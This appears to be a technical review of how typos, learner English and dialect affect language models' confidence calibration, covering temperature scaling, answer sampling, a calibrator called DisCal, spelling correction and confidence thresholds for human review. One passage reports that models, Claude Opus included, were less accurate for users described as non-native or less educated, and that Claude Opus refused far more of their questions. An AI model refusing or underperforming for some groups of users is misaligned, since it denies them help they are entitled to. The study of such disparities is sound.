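Liu and colleagues found that learner English lowered ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy by 12 to 17 points, while a 10% typo rate lowered it by less than one point. To stay as well calibrated for these learners as for writers of Standard English, the model would have to lower its average confidence by the same amount. The researchers didn't test whether it does.

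The loss may be larger than it would be for real learners. All of the learner text came from rewriting rules, and the researchers chose the lowest proficiency level to make the effect easier to see. Exam questions often depend on a technical term, and a version in beginner's English may replace that term with something vaguer, so some questions might no longer have a clear answer.

Typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy by about the same number of points on learner English as on Standard English. The paper's text instead reports that typos and learner English together lowered accuracy by about 11 points less than the sum of their separate effects, but the accuracies in its table don't support this. The table does show such a pattern for Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy fell by 10.5 points with 10% typos on Standard English but by only about one point on learner English. However, Llama's clean score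 is exactly the same as Qwen's, 69.2%, and an incorrect clean score could explain the whole effect.

On tests of following instructions, typos did more harm than learner English. A typo rate of 70% lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score from 78% to 53%, while learner English lowered it to 64%. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) also found that spelling errors in the prompt harmed performance most, while simplified sentences and other phrases typical of learners made no significant difference. The errors mainly affected whether models followed the instructions, not how well they translated. Neither study measured confidence.

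### What a model infers about the writer

Spelling and grammar can reveal something about the writer, and a model may change its answer for that reason even when the question is perfectly clear. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested the effect of information about the user by putting a short biography before each question and leaving the question itself unchanged. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described a non-native speaker or someone with little education.

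Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a non-native speaker with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The study counts refusals against accuracy, so they account for part of the drop in accuracy. A study of confidence should report refusals for each group, because a model could be equally well calibrated for both groups while answering far fewer questions for one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not measure confidence, and they warn that their invented biographies may exaggerate the effect.

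Research on prejudice asks how models judge the writer. The method in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compares the probability of a trait word *x*, such as "lazy", after *n* texts in African American English (*t<sub>a</sub>*) and the same texts in Standard English (*t<sub>s</sub>*):

$$q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x\mid t_a^i)}{p(x\mid t_s^i)}$$

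A positive value means that the model associates the word more with the African American English texts. The paper calls this score "intrinsically calibrated" because the word's probability in a neutral context cancels out of the ratio. This use of the term is unrelated to whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also uses "confidence" in a different sense. It compares the probabilities that models give to scores for a writer's traits. These probabilities differed between dialects in a small GPT-4 model, but most of the differences were close to zero in DeepSeek-V3. These findings concern unequal treatment. Calibration can't be measured here because a trait score inferred from someone's dialect has no right answer to compare with the probability.

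### Separating spelling from other differences

Comparing real messages from two groups can show which group receives more wrong answers, but not why. Suppose a model answers recipe questions with 90% accuracy and 0.85 confidence, and tax questions with 60% accuracy and 0.75 confidence, no matter who asks. If 80% of group A's questions are about recipes and 80% of group B's are about tax, the model is underconfident by 1 point for group A and overconfident by 11 points for group B. The disparity is 12 points, as large as in the earlier example, even though spelling has no effect.

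ECE can differ even more between real tasks. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, Jev's ECE was 0.063 for Indian English features and 0.538 for judging empathy in conversations.

Length matters too, because a longer message has more places for a misleading error. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues changed about 14% of the words in two English datasets. Averaged over six languages, accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 points for most models in sentence inference, where the texts had a mean length of 27 words. It fell by less than one point for requests of about nine words, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

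The amount of noise can also differ between groups. In the inference data, 14% of English words and 9% of Hindi words contained an error. The multilingual BERT model lost 10.6 points in English and 3.0 in Hindi, and some of that gap probably reflects the difference in error rates. This experiment measured only accuracy.

Matched pairs remove differences in topic and required knowledge, because both versions ask the same question. They don't separate trouble with the wording from assumptions about the writer. Additional versions of each question can help with that:

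| Version of the question | What a difference from the standard version shows |
|---|---|
| Rewritten by a speaker of the dialect | Total effect of the dialect |
| Standard text after a sentence saying that the writer speaks the dialect | Effect of knowing who is writing |
| Standard text with random typos | Effect of unfamiliar spelling |

The disparity is the difference in overconfidence between each version and the standard one, measured on identical questions. The second row is only a rough guide, because a direct statement about the writer may affect the model more than a few dialect words would. Rewriting can also change the length, so a study should report the length of every version.

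### What rule-based conversion gets wrong

Asking people to rewrite thousands of questions is expensive, so many researchers use software instead. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) converts Standard English into dialects using rules taken from the linguistics literature and checked by native speakers. Researchers can turn each rule on or off to test one grammatical feature at a time or make the dialect gradually stronger.

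Dialect rules miss many choices that real speakers make. In Lin and colleagues' data, one speaker changed "encode the answer" to "wrap it up", which no rule about verb endings or negation would produce. When the researchers applied dialect rules to the same questions, accuracy fell as they added more features, but even the strongest version reduced it less than the speakers' own rewriting did. A rule-based test may therefore underestimate how far a model's confidence needs to fall.

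Text converted into dialect by a language model sounds more natural, but Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier converter relied too much on pronunciation spellings such as "dat" for "that", which are unsuitable for a study of written dialect. They supplied their own converter with rules for 11 grammatical features, and native speakers preferred its output in 74 to 79% of comparisons.

Converting a question into dialect can change its meaning, even when the result sounds natural. When Zhou and colleagues converted their questions back to Standard English, they measured 93.7% semantic equivalence. If this means that the meaning changed in 6.3% of the questions, and the right answer changed with it, wrong answer keys could account for about 5 of the 12 points that GPT-4 lost and would make the model look overconfident by the same amount. Some of the changes may have occurred during the conversion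 back, which would make the effect smaller.

Starting from real dialect text avoids artificial dialect but makes the standard version artificial. Tweets also rarely contain a question with a known answer, which is necessary for measuring calibration. The questions from Lin and colleagues have known answers, and people wrote the dialect versions. Other speakers of the dialect checked that each version sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that it kept the essential information.

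Their 1,216 pairs would work well for measuring confidence by dialect. If, for a fifth of the questions, the rewriting changed whether a model was right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.3 percentage points. The test could then reliably detect a disparity of about 4 points, as long as confidence varied much less between the two versions than correctness did.

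## Correcting confidence on noisy input

A system can correct a model's confidence on misspelled text without changing the model. Rescaling the confidence takes the least computation and can bring its average closer to accuracy, but does little to show which answers are wrong. Comparing several answers to the same question can improve both the match with accuracy and the detection of wrong answers, but takes more computation. Another option is to correct the spelling first, although nobody seems to have measured how this affects confidence. Training on noisy text changes the model itself, and for LLaDA it raised selective AUROC from 0.575 to 0.637 but barely reduced the overconfidence.

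### Temperature scaling

A model gives every option, or every possible next token, a raw score *z<sub>k</sub>*. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two options, for example, a temperature of 2.69 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.75. As *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the options keep the same order, so the model chooses the same answer and its accuracy doesn't change.

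Developers usually choose the temperature on a set of questions with known answers. They take the value that minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

In their 2023 study of noisy text classification, Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperature on clean emotion messages. BERT was already well calibrated on these, so the best temperature was 1.03, which barely changes the model's confidence. It therefore did little to correct the overconfidence that appeared with typos, lowering ECE from 0.099 to 0.096 at 10% noise and from 0.301 to 0.292 at 50%. Brom found that confidence thresholds calibrated on clean text also failed under typos.

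Ordinary temperature scaling helped more on the study's other two tasks. It lowered BERT's average ECE across all kinds and levels of noise from 0.133 to 0.079 on QNLI and from 0.083 to 0.049 on AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories. BERT was probably overconfident on the clean text of both tasks, and scaling could correct that part of the error.

### Raising the temperature with the noise

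Zhang and colleagues proposed raising the temperature according to how much the noise changes the model's output:

$$T_{\text{noisy}}=(1+\text{shift})\times T_{\text{clean}}$$

The more successful of their two measures of shift uses entropy, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the options are about equally likely. With *H* for the entropy of the model's probabilities, the shift is the relative increase from clean to noisy text:

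$$\text{shift}=\frac{H_{\text{noisy}}-H_{\text{clean}}}{H_{\text{clean}}}$$

For BERT on the emotion messages, the average temperature rose from 1.03 to 2.69, which implies an average shift of 1.61. The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between the distributions of the model's outputs on clean and noisy text. Neither measure requires correct labels for the noisy messages.

The table compares these methods with ordinary temperature scaling and ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the original probabilities, the scaled ones and equal probabilities for all options. The last column averages results over two models, three tasks, four kinds of noise and five noise strengths.

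| Method | Temperature, BERT on emotion messages | ECE, BERT on emotion messages | ECE, average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.217 | 0.149 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 1.03 | 0.212 | 0.117 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 1.32 | 0.164 | 0.096 |
| Shift measured by discrepancy | 1.39 | 0.155 | 0.076 |
| Shift measured by entropy | 2.69 | 0.076 | 0.046 |

The entropy version had the lowest average ECE, although the discrepancy version did slightly better on QNLI. On the emotion messages, the entropy version beat ensemble scaling at the four higher noise strengths but not at the lightest, so it may add little for ordinary typing errors.

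The method is harder to use outside an experiment because the printed formula calculates the shift for each message before averaging, which requires a clean version of every noisy message. The formula can also give extreme values. With two options, a fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.9 raises entropy to about 41 times its original value, a shift of about 40 from a single message. Averaging the entropy of the clean messages and of the noisy messages before calculating the shift avoids both problems, but the two sets must then cover similar topics, or harder messages would look like noisier ones.

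A single temperature for a whole batch also works poorly when only some messages contain errors. If 10% of the messages were as noisy as those in the experiment and the rest were clean, the average shift would be about 0.16 and the temperature about 1.20. This temperature is far too low for the noisy messages and slightly too high for the clean ones.

### Why scaling didn't improve LLaDA's ranking

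Yadav and colleagues fitted a temperature for LLaDA on 200 questions and tested it on 400 others, all with swapped letters. ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.133, but selective AUROC stayed at 0.575. A more elaborate version of temperature scaling, designed for diffusion models, gave the same two figures.

With two answer options, temperature scaling applies the same increasing function to every confidence, so the ranking of answers and the AUROC stay the same. At a temperature of 10, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.61 and one of 0.97 becomes 0.59. If the first answer was wrong and the second was right, the wrong answer still ranks higher. With three or more options, scaling can slightly change how answers to different questions rank, because the result also depends on the scores of the rejected options. But scaling adds no information about which answers are wrong, so there is no reason to expect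 AUROC to improve much.

The remaining ECE of 0.133 probably comes from a limit on how far temperature scaling can lower confidence. The fitted temperature was at the top of the range the researchers searched, so a wider range would have lowered confidence further. But if scaling treats each answer as a choice between right and wrong, even an infinite temperature can't bring a confidence of 0.98 below 0.50. LLaDA's accuracy was 0.372, so an overconfidence of at least 0.128 would remain. On clean text, where accuracy was above one half, scaling lowered ECE from 0.410 to 0.015.

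A method that can reach lower confidence values would reduce ECE further but might not improve the ranking of answers. Yadav and colleagues also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar answers in the labelled set. This can change the order of answers, but selective AUROC fell slightly, to 0.562. LLaDA's confidence seems to contain too little information about correctness for any method that adjusts only that number to help much.

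Raising the temperature based on the entropy shift probably wouldn't fix LLaDA's overconfidence either, because the method relies on the model becoming less certain on corrupted text, and LLaDA barely did. If we treat its average confidence as the probability of being right in a two-way choice between right and wrong, a temperature of about 18 would lower confidence on clean text from 0.988 to 0.56, matching accuracy. On corrupted text, the rise in entropy would increase the temperature to about 25, and confidence would be 0.54, still 17 points above accuracy.

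### Sampling more answers

Extra answers provide information that a single confidence value lacks. Yadav and colleagues compared LLaDA's original answer with further answers to the same corrupted question and used the level of agreement as the confidence in the original answer. This doesn't change accuracy, because the system still gives the original answer.

| Extra answers | Times the model runs | ECE | Selective AUROC |
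|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer-token confidence) | 1 | 0.610 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.394 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.286 | 0.771 |
| 3 | 4 | Not reported | 0.799 |
| 5 | 6 | Not reported | 0.823 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.117 | 0.842 |

The first extra answer accounted for about half of the total gain in AUROC. A single extra answer either matches the original or doesn't, so AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the match rates for right and wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.711 therefore means that the extra answer matched right answers about 42 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This helps with ranking, but a confidence score with only two possible values is too coarse to be well calibrated, and ECE was still 0.394.

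Each extra answer requires a full run of the model, so ten extra answers take 11 times the computation of a single answer, and the last five raised AUROC by only 0.019. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. With only one extra answer, combining it with the readout of LLaDA's hidden states raised AUROC from 0.711 to 0.754. With three or more, agreement alone was better than the combination.

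A system that already has 11 answers could also return the most common one. This raised LLaDA's accuracy from 37.2% to 41.5% but lowered the AUROC of the agreement score from 0.842 to 0.778, probably because majority voting replaces many of the original answers that match few of the others, which are easy to identify as doubtful. The errors that remain are mostly ones the model makes repeatedly.

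Sampling can't reveal errors that every attempt shares, such as a wrong digit from a scanner, and it may be unnecessary when the damage is light. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 ways of scoring uncertainty on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, including token probabilities, stated confidence and several sampling methods. The test changed one or two characters per question in 1,000 questions from GSM8K and 1,000 from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

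Most of the methods ranked the answers about as well with the typos as without them. The measure of ranking was the prediction rejection ratio, which compares the benefit of discarding the most uncertain answers with the best possible result. Random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1.

This doesn't contradict the results for LLaDA. One or two typos would affect 5 to 10% of the words in the 20-word question about Rosa's rolls, and a smaller share of a longer question. Bakman and colleagues also measured ranking rather than calibration in the typo experiment, so confidence could still have been too high. Still, the result suggests that an occasional typo is a weak reason to use extra compute for sampling. A better reason is that sampling often improves confidence on clean text too.

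### The DisCal calibrator

*DisCal* combines sampling with answer-token confidence. For each question, Zhang and colleagues have the model write five answers and treat the first as its response. The calibrator multiplies the answer-token confidence of that response, *C*, by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$\hat C=C\times\sigma(w_H H+w_S S+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*H* is the entropy of the five answers, and *S* is the share of the most common one. Zhang and colleagues fitted the three weights to answers from DeepSeek 7B on GSM8K training questions with errors in 30% of the words. The fit penalised squared error in the confidence, wrong answers that ranked above right ones, and differences between confidence and accuracy within bins. The resulting weights were *w<sub>H</sub>* = −3.11, *w<sub>S</sub>* = 1.21 and *b* = 0.90, which they used for every model and dataset.

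In the question about Jerry's dice, three answers were 25% and two were 100%. The entropy is

$$H=-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4=0.673$$

and the calibrated confidence is

$$\hat C=0.9995\times\sigma(-3.11\times0.673+1.21\times0.60+0.90)=0.9995\times\sigma(-0.467)\approx0.385$$

This is well below the 60% agreement, and the first answer, 25%, matched the answer key. Zhang and colleagues say the reduction accurately reflects the uncertainty, but one question isn't enough to show that.

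Some reduction below 0.60 is reasonable, because the first answer is sometimes in the minority. If each answer were right as often as it appeared, the first answer would be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time in a three-to-two split. But the formula doesn't account for which group the first answer belongs to. If the model had written one of its 100% answers first, with the same token probabilities, the confidence for that answer would also have been 0.385.

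The house-flipping question shows the problem with this omission. One of the five attempts gave the first answer, $65,000, and two gave the right answer, $70,000. DisCal lowered the confidence in $65,000 from 0.95 to 0.06, but it would have lowered the confidence in $70,000 just as sharply if that had been the first answer.

Five answers can split in only seven ways, so the calibrator has seven possible factors. The factors in the table are calculated from the fitted weights.

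| Sizes of the groups of matching answers | Entropy | Share of the most common answer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the calibrator needs both entropy and the largest share. They prove that the share doesn't determine the entropy. For example, a share of 0.6 can go with an entropy of 0.67 or 0.95. But with five answers, each entropy in the table goes with only one share, so the share adds no information once the entropy is known.

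They also tested the calibrator with one part removed at a time. Removing the share raised the ECE of the Skywork model on GSM8K from 0.059 to 0.186 but left selective AUROC at 0.824. They may not have refitted the other weights after removing it. In that case, the factor for five matching answers would drop from 0.89 to 0.71, which could account for most of the rise in ECE.

Removing the answer-token confidence instead gave an ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.816. The method could therefore still be useful with commercial services that don't provide token probabilities.

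### DisCal compared with other confidence scores

The table gives ECE and selective AUROC for DeepSeek 7B when 30% of the words contain errors. Mean token entropy measures confidence by how spread out the model's probabilities were at each token it wrote. Semantic entropy groups answers with similar meanings and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The untrained version of DisCal uses weights of −1, 1 and 0.

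| Method | SVAMP (ECE / AUROC) | GSM8K (ECE / AUROC) | AIME (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token confidence | 0.27 / 0.64 | 0.36 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.69 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.11 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.25 / 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.23 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| Stated confidence after self-critique | 0.24 / 0.61 | 0.32 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.68 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.09 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.81 | 0.28 / 0.74 |
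| DisCal, untrained | 0.13 / 0.83 | 0.12 / 0.84 | 0.11 / 0.89 |
| DisCal | 0.05 / 0.82 | 0.05 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.89 |

Across four models and three datasets, DisCal had the lowest ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons and the highest AUROC in nine. The untrained version ranked DeepSeek 7B's answers almost as well, so training mainly improved ECE. On AIME, DisCal lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.771 to 0.063 without new training for that model.

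The paper's headline claim that DisCal reduces ECE by up to 39.21% refers to percentage points. On AIME, DeepSeek 7B's ECE fell from 0.4718 to 0.0797, which is an 83% reduction relative to the original error. The claimed 31.44% improvement in AUROC is also a difference in points, from 0.584 to 0.899.

The comparison between DisCal and agreement is less even than it looks in the table, because Zhang and colleagues scored agreement on the most common answer and DisCal on the first one. For LLaDA, switching from the original answer to the most common one lowered the AUROC of agreement by 0.064. DisCal's lead over agreement for DeepSeek 7B on GSM8K is only 0.036, so the choice of answer might explain all of it. The lead on AIME is 0.15, which is harder to explain this way.

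DisCal was also trained on labelled examples, which the agreement score did not use. A fairer test would use the same examples to measure how often the first answer is right at each level of agreement, then use that accuracy as the confidence. This could remove much of DisCal's advantage in ECE.

Semantic entropy may have performed poorly because the researchers grouped the numerical answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Answers such as $65,000 and $70,000 could have similar embeddings and fall into the same group, which would hide the disagreement. DisCal treats them as different. Semantic entropy did much better on LLaDA's corrupted questions, with an AUROC of 0.791 after ten extra answers.

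### No test on clean text

Zhang and colleagues don't report DisCal's results on clean text. All their ECE and AUROC tables are for text with errors in 30% of the words. At 10% and 20%, they report how far DisCal lowered the models' confidence, but not whether the lower confidence was closer to the models' accuracy.

DisCal may be underconfident on easy clean questions, because it gives a confidence of only 0.89 even when all five answers match and the token probabilities are 1. If 97% of such answers are right, it is underconfident by 8 percentage points. Something similar happened on the corrupted AIME problems, where 91 to 94% of DeepSeek 7B's answers in the highest confidence bins were right.

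On clean GSM8K questions, DeepSeek 7B's ECE was 0.097, so it was overconfident by at most about 10 points. The factor of 0.89 would lower its average confidence by about 10 points even if all five answers matched on every question, and any disagreement would lower it further. Its average confidence might still end up close to its accuracy, but a model that was better calibrated before the correction would probably become underconfident.

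DisCal helped greatly with the kinds of error where the original ECE was high, but very little with those where it was low.

| Kind of error, 30% of words | SVAMP, ECE before → after | GSM8K, ECE before → after | AIME, ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.38 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.06 |
| Insertion | 0.32 → 0.07 | 0.49 → 0.13 | 0.46 → 0.07 |
| Deletion | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.12 | 0.28 → 0.10 |
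| Swap | 0.12 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.16 |

With swaps on SVAMP, DisCal lowered ECE only from 0.116 to 0.114, but it raised selective AUROC from 0.66 to 0.90, so it could still be worth using to choose which answers to check. Most ordinary messages will have far fewer errors than the text DisCal was fitted on. Before using its output as a probability on them, a developer should measure ECE and average confidence on clean questions and refit the weights on a realistic mixture.

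### Correcting the spelling first

Correcting the text before the model answers could prevent some errors instead of only flagging them. The best direct evidence concerns accuracy. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 correct damaged instructions, such as one beginning "Evaluane the sentiment", before carrying them out. The tasks were judging grammar, recognising whether a passage answers a question, and classifying the tone of film reviews.

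Without correction, character errors made the models lose 7.7% of their accuracy on average. One round of correction reduced the loss to 1.6%, and up to five rounds reduced it only to 1.5%. Correcting already clean instructions made almost no difference. A different method, which replaced important words with more predictable ones, increased the loss to 11.0%, which suggests that predictable wording is a poor guide to what the writer meant.

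Correction may help less with users' questions than these results suggest. Agrawal and colleagues searched for especially harmful errors, which left a large loss to recover. They also put the errors in the instructions, not in the texts to be classified. An instruction such as "classify the sentiment" is easy to guess from a few intact words, whereas a misspelled name or a missing "not" in a question may be impossible to recover.

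No published study appears to have compared a model's confidence before and after spelling correction. In the nearest experiment, Yadav and colleagues had LLaDA rewrite corrupted questions it had answered wrongly with high confidence. Its second answer was right for 23% of them, or about 54 of the 400 test questions. This would have raised accuracy by 13 or 14 percentage points if rewriting the other questions didn't turn any right answers into wrong ones. But the researchers didn't rewrite the questions LLaDA had answered correctly, so we don't know how many of those answers would have changed. They also don't report the model's confidence in its second answers.

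Wrong corrections are especially dangerous for calibration because the corrected text usually reads well. *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG* (2025) describes a language model that changed a question about Murdoch's "remarried wife" to one about his "ex-wife". A model could answer the new question correctly and with justified confidence, but the user would still get the wrong person. In another example, the correcting model missed a university's name because it lacked the local knowledge to recognise it.

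Correction carries similar risks in medicine. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to correct speech transcripts. The model fixed about two thirds of the medical terms that were wrong by fewer than five characters. On one dataset, it also removed 54 wrongly inserted terms for how to give a medicine, such as by mouth or by injection. But it added 12 wrong medicine names and dropped four body measurements from the transcripts.

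Even rare mistakes by a typo corrector can cancel its benefit when most messages are clean. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages contain harmful typos, and a model answers 90% of the clean messages and 70% of the damaged ones correctly. A corrector that fully restores 75 of the damaged messages adds about 15 correct answers. If it also changes the meaning of 2% of the 900 clean messages, it loses about 16.

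As simple safeguards, the system can reject any correction that changes a number, and leave names and valid dialect forms alone. It can also have the model answer both the original and the corrected text, and lower the confidence if the answers differ. A wrong correction that changes the answer would then at least reduce the confidence. This check requires one extra answer plus the correction, and unlike repeated sampling, it tests whether the answer depends on how the text is read.

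An experiment could measure these effects by asking each question in clean, corrupted, and corrupted-then-corrected form. Running the corrector on the clean questions as well would show how often it does harm. The main measure would be the share of wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. Correction could reduce the total number of errors but increase this share if the remaining errors come from fluent text with the wrong meaning.

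## Setting a confidence threshold for noisy traffic

Many companies use software that acts on an answer if its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person for review. Rossum, whose software reads data from business documents, sets the threshold at 0.975 by default and holds a document for review unless every field passes. UiPath's *Selecting label confidence thresholds* describes using thresholds to sort customer emails.

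A target of 95% accuracy applies to the accepted answers as a group, so the confidence threshold for each answer can be lower than 0.95. Suppose a calibrated model gives 900 answers a confidence of 0.98 and another 100 a confidence of 0.80. If the software accepts all 1,000, about 962 are right, so a threshold of 0.80 meets the 95% target. The least confident of the accepted answers can still be much less reliable than the group as a whole.

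A product's "confidence" score may measure something other than the probability that an answer is right. For four of the models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, it measures how concentrated the probability is on a few options. An answer with a probability of 0.896 had a "confidence" of only 0.632. The thresholds below apply to the probability of the chosen option.

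A company that knows what errors cost can calculate a threshold directly. If a review costs *C<sub>r</sub>* and a wrong automatic action costs *C<sub>e</sub>*, the cheapest policy for a calibrated model is to accept an answer when

$$c>1-\frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a wrong action costs ten times as much as a review, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 0.9. This threshold is too low if typos make the model overconfident. An operator who needs to promise a certain accuracy can instead count right and wrong answers, which doesn't require calibrated confidence.

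### Why the threshold needs a safety margin

A developer can choose a threshold by running the model on requests with known answers and counting the right and wrong answers above each candidate threshold. The simplest rule is to take the lowest threshold at which the observed accuracy reaches the target. This tends to pick a threshold whose true accuracy is very close to the target, so accuracy on new requests falls short of the target about half the time.

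*Learn then Test* (2021) adds a margin with an exact binomial test. If *n* labelled answers are above a threshold and *k* of them are right, the test calculates how likely at least *k* right answers would be if the true accuracy were only the target, *α*:

$$p=P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\ge k\bigr)$$

The threshold passes if *p* is at most 0.05. The table shows how many errors this allows for a promise of 95%.

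| Labelled answers above the threshold | Most errors allowed | Observed accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 200 | 4 | 98.0% |
| 500 | 16 | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 96.2% |

With fewer than 59 accepted answers, no threshold can pass. A promise of 99% requires at least 299.

The developer starts with the highest threshold that has enough labels to pass, works down, and stops at the first failure. Testing every threshold separately and keeping the lowest one that passes would make it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. For the same reason, *I-CALM* (2026), which sets thresholds on stated confidence, warns that an ordinary 95% interval at each threshold gives no valid guarantee after a search through many of them.

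Brom compared the simple rule with Learn then Test in 190 combinations of model, task, language and target, drawing the labelled sample and the test requests from the same set each time. The simple rule violated the guarantee clearly more often than the permitted 5% of the time in 147 combinations, while Learn then Test did so in none.

The margin can greatly reduce the number of requests a model handles. With a 99% target on English requests, the simple rule let the commercial decision model Jev handle an average of 880 requests in 1,000, but it missed the target in 49% of samples. Learn then Test missed it in only 2% of samples but let Jev handle just 447 requests in 1,000. This comparison was exploratory, as Brom had not fixed a hypothesis and a criterion in advance.

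Margins of this kind do not protect against a change in the traffic. Learn then Test and the alternative rule in *LEC* (2025) both assume that the labelled examples and the later requests come from the same source. Brom found that even a small change can matter. On new clean requests from the same dataset, one model's accuracy was 96.5% instead of 97.5%, and thresholds from Learn then Test failed to meet a 99% guarantee in 30% of samples.

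### Laya and Jev with typing errors

Brom's audit most directly tests how typing errors affect such a promise. It used 2,000 requests in Portuguese and the same 2,000 in English from MASSIVE, a collection of short utterances such as "open temperature". For each request, the models chose the user's intent from five options. Brom set thresholds on 1,000 requests in each language and tested them on the other 1,000.

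Besides Jev, the audit covered Laya, a small decision model with public weights. Brom tested Laya as released and after fine-tuning on 11,274 Portuguese requests. Jev should be a favourable case, because *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) found that its probabilities for multiple-choice questions were well calibrated on 37 datasets.

Brom added typos to 5, 10 or 20% of the words by replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys, or by dropping, doubling or swapping letters. Brom also swapped neighbouring words and removed capitals, punctuation and accents. Mixed noise combines all of these changes. Word swaps and missing punctuation had almost no effect on their own.

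Brom drew 1,000 random samples of clean labelled requests and used each one to set a threshold. The last two columns give the share of these thresholds for which accuracy among the accepted answers fell below the promised 95%.

| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 10% typos | Accuracy, 10% mixed noise | Accuracy, 20% mixed noise | Promise broken, clean | Promise broken, 10% mixed noise |
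|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 93.4% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 63.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Laya, released | English | 81.6% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 72.6% | 1% | 18% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 93.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 0% | 97% |

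Jev lost only 1.3 points of accuracy on noisy English text, but its threshold's guarantee failed in 75% of draws. The fine-tuned Laya was the most accurate model on clean text, but its guarantee failed almost every time on noisy text. These thresholds came from a Bayesian rule with a safety margin, and Learn then Test did no better. Brom writes that the guarantee held for every system on clean text, but it failed for the released Laya in 18% of draws in Portuguese.

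Brom planned the noise analysis before running it but classes it as exploratory. The paper shows how many errors got past the threshold, but it gives neither average confidence nor ECE for the noisy requests, so readers can't tell how far confidence fell.

Brom separately searched for the most damaging typos. A single typo in a request changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned Laya's answers to 200 Portuguese requests, and the model's median confidence in those answers before the typo was 0.9999.

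### Why a small loss is enough

The slack in a promise is the accuracy among accepted answers minus the promised accuracy. On clean English requests, a 95% promise let the software accept more than 99% of Jev's answers, and 96.2% of the accepted ones were right. The slack was therefore 1.2 points, and noise lowered accuracy by 1.3:

$$96.2\%-1.3\%=94.9\%<95\%$$

With mixed noise, Jev answered 948 of the 1,000 English requests correctly, so accepting every answer gives 94.8% accuracy. Rejecting three of the wrong answers and none of the right ones would raise this to 948 out of 997, or 95.1%. In three quarters of the draws, the threshold set on clean text was too low to remove enough errors, but accuracy missed the target by only a fraction of a point.

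Jev's answers to noisy Portuguese text were less accurate than its answers to noisy English text, but the guarantee failed far less often in Portuguese. Jev's accuracy on clean English text was high enough for a very lenient threshold. On clean Portuguese text it was about 95%, so the software needed a stricter threshold to leave a safety margin. The stricter threshold also removed some of the errors caused by noise.

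Slack also explains what happened when Brom applied Jev's English threshold to 51 other language versions of the requests. The promise held in the eight versions where accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and failed in the 43 where it fell by 1.2 or more.

These figures describe traffic in which every request has gone through the noise generator. If only a share *s* of the requests is noisy and noise lowers accuracy by *d*, the promise holds over all the traffic as long as

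$$s\times d\le\text{slack}$$

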